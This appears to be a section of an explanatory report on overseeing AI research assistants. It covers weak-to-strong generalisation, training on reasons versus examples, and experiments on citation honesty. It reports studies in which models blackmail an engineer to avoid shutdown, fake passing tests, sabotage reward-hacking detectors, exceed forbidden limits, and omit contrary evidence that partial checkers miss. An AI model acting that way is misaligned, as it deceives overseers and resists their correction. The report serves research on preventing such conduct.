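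Carlsmith proposes using research that people can check to help them evaluate research they can't. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well, so Carlsmith is optimistic about automating it. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how models generalise and what happens inside them. The results would help people evaluate conceptual research, whose claims no experiment can settle. Experiments on citation checking would fit easily into such a programme because they need few resources and their answers can be checked.

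Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy, where people agree less about what counts as good work, and that the results might show that even the best oversight methods are of limited help. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the job split into small tasks and AI systems debating the issues for them. But Carlsmith is interested in overseeing research at the level of the best human experts, which should be substantially easier than overseeing research far beyond that level.

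### From easy to hard and from weak to strong

Experiments on carry-over have mostly tested skill, such as whether a model that learns from easy questions can answer hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) used questions ranging from third-grade science to university-level subjects. Models trained on the easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for anyone who can label only easy cases. However, the hard questions had known answers and were mostly more difficult versions of the same kind of task. Moving from "does Smith report 30%?" to "should doctors prescribe the drug?" changes the kind of question as well as its difficulty.

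Weak-to-strong experiments instead use a supervisor that is weaker than the student. In the work by Burns and colleagues, the strong model recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks, but usually only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Predicting preferences is arguably closer to judging a research report, so the figure of about half is probably too optimistic for research assistants.

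The effect of labelling mistakes also depends on whether they are random or systematic, which average accuracy doesn't show. If a supervisor's mistakes are random, a strong student has no pattern to copy and may learn the rule behind the correct labels. If the supervisor always makes the same mistake, such as trusting any trial from a famous journal, the student can learn that mistake as easily as the rule. Tasks that are hard to supervise are by definition those where people make systematic mistakes.

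AI agents now do weak-to-strong research, using performance gap recovered as their target. Leike counts this metric among the measures that make alignment research tractable. But researchers can calculate it only on tasks that have an answer key, and they still have to judge whether the method that scores best will work elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues add that a hidden flaw in such a measure affects all the research that targets it, and that the danger will grow when agents start to invent their own measures.

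The experiment closest to citation checking is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including making claims that a provided source does not support and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once. The researchers then ran a further test that the agents had never seen.

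The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten behaviours. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Rewarding a research assistant for its citations alone may therefore not make it honest. Rewarding it on a mixture of tasks, some with citations and some without, seems more likely to work.

Chen and colleagues tested whether improvements carried over between different measures of the same behaviour, but not whether they carried over from supported claims to sound conclusions. They distinguish their tests from hard-to-supervise tasks because they could use an objective benchmark to judge whether each fix worked. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the team did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

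### Teaching an action or teaching the reason for it

The best evidence about honesty and related behaviour comes from work on Anthropic's Claude models. In an earlier study, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so fairly often. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to stop this.

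They first generated about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In every one, the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave. They then produced a version in which the assistant also tended to discuss its ethics and values. The third kind of training used conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

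| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions only | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

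Thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect. Adding reasons worked much better, and the advice data matched the result of the largest set of test-like cases with about 1/28 as much text.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran broader automated audits, in which an AI system tries to provoke many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score. The first result is a particular problem for overseers because such training improves a model's test results without improving its behaviour much elsewhere, which makes the test less useful.

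The experiments don't fully establish that reasons generalise and examples don't, because the advice data differed from the test-like cases in its situations as well as in its reasoning. The quality of the answers also made a large difference. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no additional training.

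These results complicate one of Leike's reasons for optimism, which is that this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost nothing with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models trained on cases resembling the test, and that it still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike its training. Leike also relies on automated audits, in which Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier models. The progress was therefore real, but narrower than the near-zero rate suggests.

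Other attempts to shape a model's general character have had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a different model and different documents. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI behaviour.

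Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Overseers may also find these failures harder to notice in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may therefore reveal less about how it reached a conclusion.

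None of these studies trained a model on citations and then tested it on claims that no source could settle. Applied to citations, their results suggest that training a model on examples of correct references might teach it little beyond how to write references. Training it on explanations of why a source fails to support a claim, or why omitting a contrary trial misleads the reader, might carry over further. Researchers could compare the two with fairly little work, since people can write such explanations for citations whose status they already know.

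### When shortcuts spread

Bad behaviour can carry over too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned in training to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program report success when the code had failed. Once it started cheating, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

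The spread seems to depend partly on what the model associates with cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it continued to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. It is unclear whether learning to pad a report with weak references would lead to other misbehaviour, because a model might learn the padding either as a harmless convention of the format or as a way of deceiving the reader.

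Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tasks in which breaking the rules earned a higher reward. In one task, an agent had to complete jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. It could complete more jobs by exceeding the limit, which the instructions forbade. Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded such violations. After 128 rounds of training, the model committed a rewarded violation in 97.9% of attempts. In another task, training raised the reported score for repairing software while the model actually repaired less.

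Violations also appeared in new tasks, including some where the original model had committed none. But good behaviour carried over too. Shen trained another version on tasks about limited resources, with a penalty for any violation. On 32 unfamiliar tasks where the requirements for evidence changed during the work, this version finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the version trained only on task rewards. Both versions completed all the useful work. This is probably the most hopeful result for citations, because the new tasks had different rules from those in training.

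The penalty worked with a checker that never missed a violation. In an ideal case, a penalty makes the honest strategy best if it is larger than the extra reward from cheating. If a checker catches only some violations, the condition becomes:

catch rate × penalty > extra reward from cheating

Suppose that leaving out an awkward trial raises a report's reward by 0.3 and the penalty for being caught is 1. If a checker catches 90% of omissions, the expected penalty is 0.9, so honesty is the better strategy. If it catches only 10%, the penalty would have to be more than 3 to make honesty the better strategy. Developers can raise penalties, but a large penalty also makes false alarms more harmful and may teach a model to avoid difficult subjects. Invented references are easy to penalise effectively but omissions are not, so a model could learn to avoid inventing references while still leaving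 out awkward trials.

### Two substitutes for the missing answer key

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes: tasks that experts can judge but overseers cannot, and research finished after the model's training data ends.

Researchers could ask a panel of specialists to assess a set of recommendations like the one about drug X. Laypeople would then judge the same recommendations with the help of several oversight methods already tested on citations. If the methods that worked best on citations also worked best on recommendations, citations would be a useful proxy for comparing methods. The researchers would need a fair number of methods, because with only six, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

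The panel is a substitute only where specialists are reliable. If they all trust the same flawed questionnaire, the experiment will reward overseers for trusting it too. The gap between a layperson and a specialist may also differ from the gap between a specialist and a very capable AI system. A specialist can usually explain an argument to a layperson using familiar ideas, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that future AI systems may rely on concepts that no human expert can follow.

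Researchers can avoid relying on a panel's opinion by testing models on finished research. Suppose a model's training data ends in January and the results of a large trial of drug X are published in June. Researchers could ask the model, using only papers available in January, whether Smith's finding will hold up, and compare its answer with the trial results. They could also give an agent the notes, code and intermediate results from a completed project and measure how well it continues the work compared with people.

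This tests whether a conclusion turned out to be right, which is what an overseer cares about, but it is difficult to do well. A research assistant with ordinary web access could find the June trial, so the researchers have to block every later page, including news stories and updated encyclopedia articles. Suitable questions are also scarce, and they become unusable once a newer model has learned the answers. An experiment comparing two methods on different questions would need about 356 questions per method to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, because more research has been completed since they were trained. But older models are weaker, so the results may not apply to the models that people most need to oversee.

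The later result can also be wrong, and the questions that get one are not typical. Scientists are more likely to run a large trial of a promising or controversial drug than of an obscure one. Some questions never get a result, such as how many relapses are as bad as one case of liver damage.

Researchers could test a research assistant's honesty by placing a trial that contradicts Smith among its search results, confirming from the log that the assistant opened it, and counting how often its final reports mention it. They would then know about omissions that an overseer who saw only the report could not detect. Running the test on two versions of the same assistant, only one of which had been trained to cite well, would show whether that training also makes the assistant more likely to disclose evidence when a citation check would not reveal its absence.
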